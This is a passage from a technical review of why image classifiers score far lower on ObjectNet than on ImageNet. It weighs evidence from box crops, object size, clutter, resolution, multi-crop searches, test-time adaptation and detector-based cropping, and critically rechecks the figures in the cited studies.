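The most obvious objection is that Borji knew the label when drawing the box, so the crop gives the classifier help it would not get in ordinary use. Someone who knows that a photo contains a spatula can find it even when it is half hidden under a tea towel. Barbu and colleagues wanted a test that predicts how well a model will work for its users, and accuracy on hand-drawn boxes does not predict that.

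A program could try to find the object, but it would have to be very reliable. If it picks the right object in a share d of the photos, and the classifier is always wrong on the rest, the accuracy of the BiT-S version of R152x4 would be d × 41.6%. To match the 36.0% that the network gets on whole photos, d would have to be at least 87%. For BiT-L, it would have to be at least 92%. The program also couldn't determine from a photo of a mug and a laptop that the label is "mug".

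The boxes also help when a photo contains several nameable objects, because they show which one the network should name. ImageNet's photographers usually made this clear by moving close to their subject. Boxes therefore suit a test of whether a network can recognise an object in an odd pose, which is what the 2019 paper set out to explain, but not a test of how the network would handle the whole photo.

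A further difficulty is that Borji cropped only the ObjectNet photos and compared the results with accuracy on whole ImageNet photos. The gap on equal terms is the one between boxed ImageNet and boxed ObjectNet. Compared with the original gap, it is smaller by

(ObjectNet boxed − ObjectNet whole) − (ImageNet boxed − ImageNet whole).

Borji and the BiT developers measured how cropping to boxes changed accuracy on ObjectNet, but not on ImageNet. If boxes also raised ImageNet accuracy by 2 points, for example, a gain of 6 points on ObjectNet would close the gap by only 4. Later work on zooming suggests that ImageNet accuracy could rise in this way. But a tight box could also lower it by removing helpful surroundings. Borji gives the example of a keyboard, which a network may recognise partly from the monitor next to it. Both Borji and the BiT developers could have tested boxes on ImageNet, because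 the contest's organisers had people draw them for a separate task, locating the object.

Cropping to the box removes the other objects and also enlarges the one that remains. The 600-pixel mug is 51 pixels across after a centre crop and 224 after a box crop, which gives the network 19 times as many pixels of it. Borji explains the gain mainly by the removal of clutter, but a network might do just as well with the laptop still in view if the mug were larger. To separate the two effects, one could black out everything outside the box and leave the object at its original size, or shrink the box crop back to that size and place it on a plain background.

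Borji came closest to separating the effect of background from that of object size, in an experiment with ten COCO classes. Borji trained a small network, ResNet-18, separately on whole images, on boxes, and on objects cut out along their outline and placed on a dark background. Accuracy and robustness improved at each step. In Borji's released code for cut-out objects, the cut-out fills the same 224-pixel square as the box would, so the object is equally large in both. The improvement from box to cut-out should therefore come from removing the background left inside the box. This suggests that background matters even when the object is large, but the experiment was small, with 700 training images and 300 test images for each network, and it did not use ObjectNet photos. It also doesn't show how much of the gain from whole photo to box comes from reducing clutter and how much from enlarging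 the object, because that step changes both.

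## How much does the size of the object in the image matter?

Box crops also enlarge the object, which could matter by itself because ImageNet classifiers learn mostly from objects that fill much of the frame. In one experiment with objects pasted into photos, shrinking the objects from 112 to 56 pixels wide lowered a standard network's accuracy by 27 to 40 points. The effect on ObjectNet is probably much smaller. Most networks do better on ObjectNet with a larger input, but even box crops, which address both size and clutter, recover only about 5 to 15 of the 40-45 points lost.

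### Why objects look smaller at test time

The usual training procedure picks a random rectangle that covers between 8% and 100% of the photo's area and resizes it to fit the network's input. If the rectangle covers a quarter of the photo, the object looks twice as wide as it would in the full photo. The centre crop used for testing doesn't enlarge objects in this way.

Touvron and colleagues worked out how the two sizes compare for the same object in the same photo:

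r_test / r_train = σ × K_image / K_train

Here r_test is the object's width in pixels after the centre crop, and r_train is its width after the random crop. K_image is the length of the photo's shorter side after resizing for the test, usually 256 pixels, and K_train is the side length of the training input, usually 224 pixels. σ is the square root of the share of the photo's area that the random crop covers, so it lies between 0.28 and 1.

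With the smallest rectangle, the object is only about a third as wide at test time as in training. With the largest, it is 14% wider. The training procedure draws the area share evenly from its range, which makes the average value of σ

F = (2/3) × (σ₊³ − σ₋³) / (σ₊² − σ₋²) ≈ 0.71

where σ₋ = 0.28 and σ₊ = 1 are the two limits. Multiplying F by 256/224 gives the average ratio of about 0.80 that Touvron and colleagues report.

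Their calculation assumes a square photo. In other photos the mismatch is smaller, because the test procedure sets the scale by the shorter side and the training procedure sets it by the area. For a 4:3 photo, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 0.93.

The mismatch also can't explain the gap by itself, because testers centre-crop ImageNet photos too. It would widen the gap only if ObjectNet's objects were already smaller, so that the same shrinkage lowered accuracy more.

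### One object in four different inputs

If an object measures 400 by 400 pixels in the middle of a phone photo of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, the standard centre crop scales its width by 256/1,080, to 95 pixels.

| Preparation | Object's size in the input | Share of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photo squeezed to 224 × 224 | 83 × 47 pixels | 7.7% |
| Centre crop, 224 × 224 | 95 × 95 pixels | 18% |
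| Centre crop, 512 × 512 | 218 × 218 pixels | 18% |
| Tight box crop, 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 pixels | 100% |

An object can therefore be small either because it has too few pixels to show its details or because it fills so little of the input that other things dominate. A larger centre crop gives the object more pixels but leaves its share of the input at 18%, while a box crop changes both its pixel count and its share.

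### Are ObjectNet's objects smaller than ImageNet's?

An appendix to *Contemplating real-world object classification* plots the distribution of how much of the photo the object covers, both for ObjectNet's overlapping classes and for ImageNet. It doesn't give an average or median for either dataset, but Borji's bounding boxes are public, so anyone could calculate these figures for ObjectNet.

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, calculated from ImageNet's bounding boxes that objects fill about half of the image on average. *Complementary datasets to COCO* cites a median object scale for ImageNet of 0.554 relative to the image (the decimal point is missing in print). If scale means width, the median object covers about 31% of the area. Both figures could be right, because objects that fill the whole frame can raise the average well above the median.

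The 400-pixel object in the example covers 7.7% of its photo, so it would be small by ImageNet's standards. A square object that filled half of a 224-pixel input would be 158 pixels wide, compared with 95 for this one. Borji didn't print the figures that would show whether the example is typical of ObjectNet.

Borji's detection test, built from 29 ObjectNet classes, seems at first to show a large effect of object size. The EfficientDet detector had an average precision of 23.9 overall, but 0 on small objects, 5.7 on medium ones and 24.7 on large ones. Another detector, DetectoRS, had 20.3 overall, with 0 on small objects, 4.7 on medium ones and 21.8 on large ones.

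These figures provide very little evidence about the effect of size because, as Borji notes, almost all the objects are large by COCO's definition. He doesn't report how many of the 5,875 boxes are small or medium. At least one was presumably small, since COCO's standard scoring software returns −1 rather than 0 when a size group is empty. But the overall score is so close to the score for large objects that the small and medium ones can hardly have affected it.

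COCO counts an object as large if it covers more than 96 by 96 pixels, which is also a poor guide to the object's size in the image a classifier receives. In the 1,080-pixel-wide phone photo, an object at that limit would be 23 pixels wide after the standard centre crop. Borji describes shrinking the photos in another of the paper's datasets to 640 pixels on the longer side, but mentions no such step for ObjectNet.

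The scores for large objects are more informative. EfficientDet scored 64.8 on COCO's large objects and 24.7 on ObjectNet's, so it performed poorly even on objects with plenty of pixels. Part of that difference comes from the labels, however. Each ObjectNet photo has only one labelled object, so if a detector correctly finds an unlabelled laptop next to the labelled mug, the laptop counts as a false positive.

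### What happens with a larger input

Many networks accept inputs larger than the ones they learned from. Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, trained with 224-pixel inputs, on ImageNet photos at eight resolutions. These are five of the results:

| Side of the test input | 128 | 224 | 288 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% | 77.7% | 76.6% |

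Accuracy peaks at 288 pixels, where objects are 29% wider than at the standard 224 pixels and so closer to their average size in training. Before its last layer, the network averages its features over a grid, which has 7 by 7 cells for a 224-pixel input and 14 by 14 for a 448-pixel one. Accuracy declines above 288 pixels because the averages from larger grids fall outside the range the last layer was trained on.

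Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, can fix this. Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned only the last few layers, using ImageNet photos prepared as for testing. The ResNet-50 then reached 79.8% accuracy with a 320-pixel input. A better match in size therefore raises ImageNet accuracy by about 1 to 3 points, and it narrows the gap only if it raises ObjectNet accuracy by more than that.

In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) tried the same remedy on ObjectNet's overlapping classes. They tested a wide range of networks at eight resolutions: 64, 128, 224, 288, 320, 384, 512 and 768 pixels. At each resolution, they resized the photo's shorter side to 1.15 times the resolution and took a central square, so the crop always showed the same part of the scene. They tested every network both unchanged and after fine-tuning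 on centre crops of ImageNet photos.

Most of the networks were significantly more accurate on ObjectNet at their best resolution than at their standard one, and fine-tuning often brought further substantial gains. On ImageNet, fine-tuning made only a marginal difference. The paper charts the ObjectNet gains without giving exact figures, so they are hard to compare with the 40-45 point drop.

Fine-tuning on centre crops sometimes improved accuracy on ObjectNet even when the resolution stayed the same. The object had no more pixels than before, but the network had now been trained on objects at their test-time size. At least part of the problem is therefore unfamiliarity with objects of that size rather than missing detail.

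Unlike the other networks, the BiT networks didn't benefit from this kind of fine-tuning, because their standard recipe already includes it. The resolution their developers recommend was almost always the best on other datasets, but on ObjectNet a different resolution improved accuracy considerably. This fits the idea that ObjectNet's objects differ in size from those in ImageNet.

Djolonga and colleagues picked each network's best resolution using its ObjectNet results, which they note a user could not do in practice. This probably inflated the gains only slightly. The standard error is about a third of a point, so taking the highest of eight equally good results would add at most half a point. A tester who had to fix one resolution in advance could still lose more than that by choosing badly.

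Resolution mattered less in these experiments than training data and network size. When the researchers raised the number of training images from about 1 million to 13 million and trained for ten times as long, errors fell by 20-30% on most of the datasets that differ from ImageNet. They concluded that the effect of scale "overshadows all other dimensions", including resolution.

### Pasting objects into photos at a chosen size

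A tester can't change an object's size and nothing else in photos of real rooms. Djolonga and colleagues therefore built SI-Score, a set of artificial images. They cut out 614 objects, belonging to 62 classes, from photos and pasted them onto 867 nature photos without prominent objects. In the images that test size, the objects are upright and centred and cover 1% to 100% of the image, in steps of one percentage point.

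The researchers tested ResNet-50 and a deeper, wider network, ResNet-101x3, after training on different amounts of data. With more data, accuracy became more even across object sizes and improved most for objects covering 10-20% of the image. The 95-pixel object from the example fills 18% of its input, so it is in that range. Small objects in an ordinary centre crop are therefore among those that benefit most from more data, which may partly explain why BiT's accuracy on ObjectNet rose so much with more training data.

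The charts show each accuracy as a fraction of the same network's best accuracy at any size, so they measure how evenly a network performs across sizes, not how many points of accuracy it gains. The largest sizes also contain fewer long, thin objects, because the researchers dropped images in which more than 5% of the object fell outside the frame, and a broom can't cover most of a square image without extending past its edges. Some of the differences between sizes could come from which objects remain.

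A separate paper, *SI-Score* (2021), extended the tests to CLIP and to Vision Transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches. Sensitivity to size also depends on details of a network's design. Djolonga and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they rescale their internal signals, and found that one did better on smaller objects and the other on larger ones, so a single correction for size would not suit every model.

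### Small objects on unfamiliar backgrounds

Fatima and colleagues cut the contents of each bounding box out of ImageNet photos and used an image-editing model to fill the hole. They then pasted the object back at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, on either its own background or a random one. The table gives the top-1 accuracy of a ResNet-50 that scores 76.1% on the original photos.

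| Object's width | Share of the input | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 6% | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| 84 pixels | 14% | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |

Size mattered far more than position. Moving an object from the centre to the corner lowered accuracy by at most about 6 points, while halving its width from 112 to 56 pixels lowered it by 27 to 40. ConvNeXt-Base, a newer network that scores 85.9% on the original photos, was more accurate than the ResNet-50 in every condition, but it also did much worse on small objects. Its accuracy on centred objects fell from 79.8% to 59.6% on their own background and from 67.4% to 20.2% on a random one, where it lost more points than the ResNet-50 did.

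Size could explain a large part of the ObjectNet gap if these results carried over directly. An object of 95 pixels is between the two larger sizes in the table, where the ResNet-50 loses about 10 to 20 points even on the object's own background. But the editing also lowers accuracy, because each object is a visible rectangle with a strip of its old surroundings, squeezed into a square and pasted on a background partly generated by a program. Fatima and colleagues did not test a pasted object at its original size, so the table doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the editing.

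The differences between rows are more reliable than the differences from 76.1%, since all the pasted images share these flaws. The effect of shrinking an object also depends on the background. For objects in the centre of the image, going from 112 to 56 pixels lowers accuracy by 27 points on their own backgrounds and by 38 points on random ones.

The loss can't be divided neatly between object size and background, because each one's share depends on which changes first. Going from a 112-pixel object on its own background to a 56-pixel object on a random one lowers accuracy by 57 points. If the object shrinks first, size accounts for 27 of those points and the background for 30. If the background changes first, size accounts for 38 and the background for 19.

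A random background may add other objects that the network can name, as clutter does, but it also removes surroundings that would have helped. Fatima and colleagues showed how much networks use these surroundings by removing the objects and having ConvNeXt-Base classify what was left. It tended to do better on classes whose objects are usually small and off-centre, although the correlation was weak. A network that learns to recognise small things partly by their surroundings will have trouble with ObjectNet, which deliberately puts objects in unexpected rooms.

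The small objects still had enough detail for a network to recognise many of them. The researchers took another ResNet-50, trained with a more modern recipe, and fine-tuned it on equal numbers of images from every combination of size, position and background. Its accuracy on 56-pixel objects in the centre of a random background rose from 11.8% to 54.6%. Part of this gain may have come from learning to look for a pasted rectangle, which would not help with real photos.

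### Is it the size or the clutter?

Before ObjectNet existed, *Recognizing Objects In-the-wild* (2017) reported ResNet-50's accuracy separately for small, partly hidden and cluttered objects in photos taken by a robot. Accuracy was low for partly hidden objects and especially low for small ones. Training on an augmented set of images raised accuracy on the small objects by at most one point. The three groups contained different photos, so they could have differed in other ways too.

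Borji's experiment with ten COCO classes compared ResNet-18's accuracy on whole images, on objects cropped to their bounding boxes, and on objects cut out along their outlines. Going from whole images to boxes added 11 points, but this step changed both object size and clutter. Going from boxes to cut-out objects kept size constant and raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.3%. That is a difference of seven of the 300 test images, which is within the range of chance.

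Recent work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, separates the two more carefully. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) collected questions about small details that three such models answered incorrectly from the whole image but correctly after zooming in. They then tested each effect of the zoom separately. Enlarging the pixels the model had already received, without adding detail, fixed 65-74% of the errors. Hiding the background while leaving the object at its original size fixed 23-38%.

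Some of those fixes had nothing to do with the object. When the researchers used a random part of the image instead of the object, enlarging it fixed only 1-2% of the errors, while hiding everything else fixed 9-15%. The advantage of enlarging the object over hiding its surroundings is therefore larger than the difference between the raw percentages.

However, the way Ge and colleagues selected errors also favoured enlargement. The zoom they used to pick them showed the model an enlarged detail next to the whole image, clutter included, so the sample would not have contained errors that only removing the clutter could fix. They also discuss a conflicting study, *HiDe*, in which hiding the background improved accuracy and enlarging the whole image did not. They attribute the conflict to how much the model first shrinks the image. In their account, enlargement matters most after heavy shrinking,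 and removing the background helps about as much when the model receives the image at nearly full resolution.

By this measure, the 2019 test shrank its images heavily. Resizing the phone photo's shorter side from 1,080 to 256 pixels leaves about one pixel in 18, close to the strongest shrinking that Ge and colleagues tried. Even at that level, between half and three quarters of the errors that zooming fixed required no new detail. ResNet-152 is a very different kind of model, but Fatima and colleagues' fine-tuning result suggests the same.

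Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) found in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* that object size and the amount of content in an image each matter when the other is held constant. They asked models to find every copy of a given object in an image. With object size fixed, Qwen3-VL found every copy when there were two but only 22% when there were 96. The object size that models need is falling quickly. Gemini 4 needed objects less than half as wide as Gemini 3.8 did to reach the same accuracy, with width measured in the patches into which the model divides an image.

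Small size is unlikely to cause many errors on ObjectNet for current models, because they receive far larger images. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) reports that recent Claude models accept images up to 2,576 pixels long, within a limit on total area. The phone photo fits without shrinking, so the object would keep its full 400-pixel width, more than four times its width in ResNet-152's input. Vohra and Xu also found that, in a small image, all seven models they tested could read letters 6 pixels tall or smaller at least half the time. Size still matters for tiny details in very large photos, where cutting the photo into tiles raised the accuracy of Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 points. Shrinking an object can also hurt when the image is small. *CIVET* (2025) reports lower accuracy in most cases when objects were a quarter of their regular size.

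### What can be said about ObjectNet itself

The resolution test by Djolonga and colleagues comes closest to changing object size on ObjectNet while keeping the clutter the same. At 512 pixels, the object in the phone photo is more than twice as wide as at 224, and the mug, laptop and table are still around it. Most networks improved at a higher resolution, so size probably has some effect of its own. The test is imperfect because a larger input also changes the network's internal averages and enlarges the clutter too.

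Cropping to the object's box recovers 5 to 15 points of accuracy, so size alone should account for no more than that, unless the crops also lower accuracy, for example by distorting long objects or cutting away useful surroundings. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues used square crops, which avoid the distortion, and found that models still did worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, which supports the same conclusion.

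None of these studies did the reverse experiment on ObjectNet, removing the clutter while keeping the object at its original size. But two inputs in the first table show the object at almost the same size with and without its surroundings. It is 218 pixels wide in the 512-pixel centre crop and 224 pixels wide in the 224-pixel box crop. If a network fine-tuned for each input did much better on the boxes, clutter would be the more likely cause.

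## Can accuracy be recovered without being told where the object is?

So far, methods that don't use the correct label have improved on the standard centre crop by about 2 to 3 points at best. Human-drawn boxes helped partly because the person drawing them knew which object to look for. In *Zoom is what you need*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) instead cropped each photo in 324 ways and checked whether a network got any of the crops right. ResNet-50 did so for 76.8% of ObjectNet photos, compared with 36.2% for the standard crop, but picking the successful crop requires knowing the correct label.

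### How the search works

The researchers first resized each photo to 36 sizes, with the shorter side ranging from 10 to 1,024 pixels. They then divided each resized copy into a three-by-three grid and cut a 224-pixel square around the centre of each cell, padding with black wherever the square extended past the photo's edge. This produced 324 crops per photo.

Take the last section's phone photo of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, with an object 400 pixels wide. When the photo is resized to the smallest size, the object is less than 4 pixels wide. At 576 pixels, the object is 213 pixels wide and almost fills the central square. At 1,024 pixels, only about a third of the object fits in the square.

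If c_ij is 1 when the network names image i correctly from crop j, and 0 otherwise, the upper-bound accuracy over N images is

upper bound = (1/N) × Σ_i max_j c_ij

so one correct crop is enough, however many of the others are wrong. The standard centre crop is among the 324, which means that the upper bound can't be lower than ordinary accuracy.

| Network | ImageNet, one crop | ImageNet, upper bound | ObjectNet, one crop | ObjectNet, upper bound |
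|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16% | 90.03% | 14.23% | 59.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 96.78% | 36.18% | 76.83% |
| ViT-B/32 (a Vision Transformer) | 75.75% | 97.19% | 30.89% | 79.28% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03% | 96.78% | 66.32% | 93.13% |

With the best of 324 crops, AlexNet reaches 90% on ImageNet, which led Taesiri and colleagues to ask whether a decade of progress had mostly improved how well networks locate the object. The ObjectNet results support that idea less, because AlexNet is still 17 points behind ResNet-50 even with the best crop.

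### Did the gap shrink or grow?

ResNet-50's gap between the two datasets falls by about half, from 39.6 to 20.0 points. But the ratio of its ObjectNet error rate to its ImageNet error rate rises from 2.6 (63.8% and 24.3%) to 7.2 (23.2% and 3.2%). For ViT-B/32, the gap falls from 44.9 to 17.9 points and the error ratio rises from 2.9 to 7.4. CLIP starts with a gap of only 8.7 points, which falls to 3.7.

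Both calculations are correct. To see how they fit together, let e be the error rate with one crop and q the share of those errors that a better crop fixes. Then

remaining gap = e_ObjectNet × (1 − q_ObjectNet) − e_ImageNet × (1 − q_ImageNet)

For ResNet-50, q is 87% on ImageNet and 64% on ObjectNet. If q had been 50% on both, the gap would also have halved, even though better framing would have helped both datasets equally. A smaller gap in percentage points therefore doesn't show that framing was a particular problem for ObjectNet.

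The difference in points is the right measure of how much of the original drop better framing could remove, which is at most about 20 points for ResNet-50. The error ratio is more useful for understanding what kind of errors are left. The best crop fixes a smaller share of errors on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, whereas it should fix a larger share if bad framing were the main reason ObjectNet is harder.

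As with BiT, the gaps are slightly too large because the ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 classes.

### How much of the upper bound is luck?

A program allowed 324 random guesses per photo, without repeats, would always find the right name among ObjectNet's 113 classes and would find it 32.4% of the time among ImageNet's 1,000. Taesiri and colleagues report these chance baselines. Their text gives ObjectNet 313 classes, but their baseline for 36 guesses, 31.85%, matches 36/113. If the program could repeat guesses, it would succeed on 94% of ObjectNet photos and 28% of ImageNet photos.

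ResNet-50's 76.83% is therefore below chance. This is less bad than it sounds, because a network tends to give the same wrong answer to similar crops and so makes far fewer than 324 separate guesses. The chance baseline is much higher for ObjectNet than for ImageNet, so lucky hits probably raise the ObjectNet score more, which means the halved gap overstates the improvement.

A smaller set of crops gives a more informative comparison. The researchers used a greedy search to choose 36 crops for each network and dataset, adding at each step the crop that solved the most remaining images. With these, ResNet-50 reached 69.60% on ObjectNet, 38 points above chance, and 94.46% on ImageNet, 91 points above chance, so luck alone doesn't explain the upper bound. Going from 69.60% to the full 76.83% on ObjectNet took another 223 crops, each solving about six more photos on average. Some of those photos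 may have needed an unusual framing, but with so few photos per crop, luck is also a plausible explanation.

Other results in the study, from crops that make the object smaller than usual, suggest that luck plays a real part. ResNet-50 was right on at least one of these crops for 51.56% of ObjectNet photos, 15 percentage points more than with the standard crop. But averaging its predictions over such crops lowered accuracy to 25.32%, when it should have raised accuracy if shrinking the object really helped.

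The other comes from ImageNet photos in which the researchers had masked the labelled object. ResNet-50 named the masked object in 6.18% of them with one crop, but in 30.30% when a correct answer on any of 234 crops counted. That is not far above the 23.4% expected from 234 different random guesses. Taesiri and colleagues took the result as evidence that backgrounds contain useful clues. Some do, as when a monitor suggests a keyboard. But counting a correct answer on any crop also credits the network for naming objects it can't see, which makes the score a poor measure of recognition.

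### Zooming in on the centre

The simplest rule that doesn't require knowing where the object is is to enlarge every photo by the same amount and keep the middle. Taesiri and colleagues tested this with the shorter side set to 11 sizes from 128 to 448 pixels, keeping a 224-pixel square each time. At 448, the object in the phone photo is 166 pixels wide instead of 95 and fills 55% of the input instead of 18%, but the crop keeps only 14% of the photo.

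On ObjectNet, the five networks trained on ImageNet improved as the zoom increased from the standard 256 pixels. CLIP got worse whether the researchers zoomed in or out. They present these results in a chart without exact figures, so the gains can't be compared with the 40-45 point drop. A tester also can't use the chart to choose a zoom in advance.

Centre zoom works because ObjectNet's objects are reliably in the middle. The researchers calculated a separate upper bound for each of the nine positions. For ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, the bound for the centre was 25 points higher than the bound for the worst position. The difference was 23 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photos that classifiers get wrong, and fairly small on ImageNet. A network could therefore score higher on ObjectNet by learning to favour the centre, without getting better at recognising objects in odd poses.

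Taesiri and colleagues attribute this centre bias to the shape of phone photos, which have aspect ratios of 2:3 or 9:16. The geometry supports this explanation. At the standard size, a 9:16 photo measures 256 by 455 pixels, and the grid's rows are 152 pixels apart. A square crop from the top or bottom row contains only about 8 pixels of the 95-pixel object in the middle. In a 4:3 photo, where positions along the longer side are 114 pixels apart, the same crop would contain half of the object. But photo shape can't be the whole explanation, because an object that filled most of the frame would appear in all nine crops. Small objects in the centre also produce this bias, as would workers lining up each object with the guide on their screen.

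The standard centre crop also zooms in on phone photos more than it seems to, keeping about 57% of a 4:3 photo but only 43% of a 9:16 one. Any method reported to beat "the whole image" on ObjectNet should therefore also be compared with this crop.

### Why does zooming hurt CLIP?

Taesiri and colleagues suggest that cropping the photo first hurts CLIP because CLIP already zooms in internally, but their test doesn't establish this. Accuracy fell both above and below the usual size, as one would expect from any network that works best on objects of a particular size. CLIP may also rely on the surroundings more than a classifier trained on ImageNet does, because it learned from captioned web images, many of which show whole scenes. Taesiri and colleagues themselves mention that CLIP seems to need enough background, and they leave open whether its image or text component is responsible.

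They were also surprised that removing the clutter didn't help CLIP. To check how cluttered the photos are, they ran the OWL-ViT detector on the classes that ObjectNet and ImageNet share, giving it a list of 1,203 object names. It found more objects in the ObjectNet photos, which supports what Borji had judged by eye.

However, the difference may be tiny. The p-values were 0.018 and 0.037 at two confidence settings, which is weak evidence for datasets of this size. For ImageNet-A, they were below 10⁻²³⁰. If the test used all 18,574 ObjectNet photos and 50 ImageNet photos for each of 113 classes, a rough calculation from the p-value of 0.018 gives about a 51% chance that a random ObjectNet photo contains more objects than a random ImageNet photo, counting ties as half.

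The detector may have missed objects in odd poses or poor light, and counting objects doesn't measure how prominent they are. Still, if ObjectNet photos contain hardly more objects than ImageNet photos, clutter alone is a less convincing explanation for the gap. The same laptop would interfere more with recognizing a small mug than a large one.

### Combining many crops

A program can run the network on many crops instead of choosing one, then combine the predictions by taking either the average or the highest probability for each class. Taesiri and colleagues used crops they had selected on ImageNet, to avoid tuning the method on ObjectNet. The table shows the results for crops that zoom in.

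| Network | ImageNet, average | ImageNet, highest | ObjectNet, average | ObjectNet, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.30% (+1.55) | 73.24% (−2.51) | 34.22% (−1.96) | 34.56% (−1.62) |
| ViT-B/32 | 79.31% (+3.56) | 74.35% (−1.40) | 33.92% (+3.03) | 32.88% (+1.99) |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 74.45% (−0.58) | 70.01% (−5.02) | 58.10% (−8.22) | 60.20% (−6.12) |

Averaging widened the gap between the datasets for all six networks. Even ViT-B/32, which gained 3 points on ObjectNet, gained slightly more on ImageNet. Taking the highest probability narrowed the gap for the five networks trained on ImageNet, but by at most 3.4 points, and partly because their ImageNet scores fell.

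Centre bias helps explain why averaging over the nine crops works so poorly. Eight of the nine positions are off-centre, and in a phone photo many of those crops show only floor, wall or other objects. The network still predicts a label for each of them, and averaging gives those predictions as much weight as the prediction for the crop that contains the labelled object.

The same problem affects the older method of averaging ten patches, which AlexNet's inventors used. On ImageNet it raised AlexNet's accuracy from 56.16% to 59.11%, but on ObjectNet it lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 14.23% to 9.58% and VGG-16's from 28.32% to 21.80%. This also counts against Borji's suggestion that test-time augmentation explains the original team's higher scores, since this averaging would probably have lowered them.

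### Adjusting the network to each photo

A more elaborate method, MEMO, briefly retrains the network on each test photo without using its label. It makes 16 altered versions of the photo and averages the network's predictions for them into a single set of probabilities, p̄. It then changes the network's weights to reduce the entropy

H(p̄) = −Σ_k p̄_k × log p̄_k

which is low when the network gives the same confident answer to every version. Finally, the adjusted network classifies the original photo.

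MEMO normally alters photos with a mixture of rotations, colour changes and other distortions. Taesiri and colleagues replaced these with random zooms, the same kind of random crop that networks see in training. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet from 35.92% to 38.85%. The original distortions raised it to 38.38%, so most of the gain came from adjusting the network and only about half a point from the zooms.

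ImageNet accuracy also rose, from 76.13% to 77.50%, so the 2.9-point gain on ObjectNet narrowed the gap by only 1.6 points. Two other versions of ResNet-50, trained with heavier data augmentation, gained 1.8 and 2.8 points on ObjectNet.

The method reinforces the network's most common prediction across the crops. If most of them show the laptop next to the mug, it raises the probability the network assigns to "laptop". The method also seems to break ObjectNet's ban on using the photos to adjust a model's parameters.

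### Letting a detector find the object

A detector is the closest substitute for the person who drew the boxes. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) used the detector OWLv2 to find objects without specifying what kind of object to find. It gives each box a score w for how much its contents look like an object of any kind. Their program keeps the highest-scoring box and any others that score above 0.2. The classifier then labels the contents of each box with confidence p, and the program chooses the box with the largest w × p. Another version also runs the classifier on the whole photo and uses that answer when its weighted confidence is higher.

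They tested ConvNeXt V2-Tiny, a small network trained on ImageNet; EVA-02, a much larger classifier; and SigLIP2, a zero-shot classifier similar to CLIP. In the rows marked "class known", they gave the detector the correct class.

| Model and input | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, whole photo | 82.35% | 25.70% | 56.7 points |
| ConvNeXt, centre crop | 82.89% | 37.53% | 45.4 points |
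| ConvNeXt, detected crop | 82.23% | 39.25% | 43.0 points |
| ConvNeXt, detected crop, class known | 83.68% | 44.83% | 38.9 points |
| SigLIP2, whole photo | 82.12% | 60.68% | 21.4 points |
| SigLIP2, detected crop | 77.15% | 59.44% | 17.7 points |
| SigLIP2, crop and whole photo combined | 82.41% | 64.00% | 18.4 points |
| EVA-02, whole photo | 90.05% | 57.49% | 32.6 points |
| EVA-02, detected crop | 88.56% | 61.87% | 26.7 points |
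| EVA-02, detected crop, class known | 89.51% | 68.97% | 20.5 points |

Janouskova and colleagues highlight ConvNeXt's gain of 13.6 points from whole photo to detected crop. But a plain centre crop, which needs no detector, provides 11.8 of those points. Compared with the centre crop, the detector adds only 1.7 points on ObjectNet and narrows the gap by 2.4 points. Borji's low scores on whole photos have a similar problem. Janouskova and colleagues don't report a centre crop for the other two models, so EVA-02's gain of 4.4 points could also be smaller when compared with the usual centre crop.

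The ObjectNet scores here are not comparable with those in the zoom study. These models could answer with any of the 1,000 ImageNet names, while the zoom study's chance baseline implies that its models chose among 113.

Knowing the object's class adds more accuracy than the detector does on its own. It adds 5.6 points for ConvNeXt and 7.1 for EVA-02 on ObjectNet, but only about 1 point for either model on ImageNet, where the labelled object is usually the obvious one. Without the class, ConvNeXt keeps 88% of the accuracy it has when the class is known, and EVA-02 keeps 90%. The detector is therefore quite good at finding the right object, but the gain from cropping is small enough that its mistakes matter.

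The rows with the class known also indicate how much box crops help on ImageNet, which the earlier box experiments didn't measure. For ConvNeXt, the crop with the class known beats the centre crop by 7.3 points on ObjectNet and 0.8 on ImageNet, so the gap narrows by 6.5 points. This result comes from one small network and boxes drawn by a program, but it suggests that the ImageNet correction missing from the earlier experiments is small.

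Whether cropping to a detected box helps SigLIP2 on ObjectNet depends on how the program picks the box. When it multiplied each box's object score by the classifier's confidence and took the highest result, accuracy fell on both datasets, and the gap narrowed only because ImageNet accuracy fell further. When it used the object score alone, SigLIP2 reached 63.68% on ObjectNet, 3 points better than on the whole photo, so the drop under the first rule may not mean that models like CLIP do worse on crops. Multiplying by confidence may instead select a neighbouring object that SigLIP2 classifies more confidently. The simpler rule was worse on ImageNet, at 74.99%, so choosing it for its ObjectNet score would be tuning on the test set.

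An earlier method, *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping* (2023), also uses a detector to crop photos for CLIP, including ImageNet photos in which the object covers no more than 20% of the image. The detector searches only for CLIP's initial top guesses, so if those are "laptop" and "desk", it never searches for a mug. Janouskova and colleagues avoid this by searching for objects in general, and report larger gains than guided cropping on ImageNet (2.5 points compared with 1.1) and on ImageNet-A (9.6 compared with 2.6).

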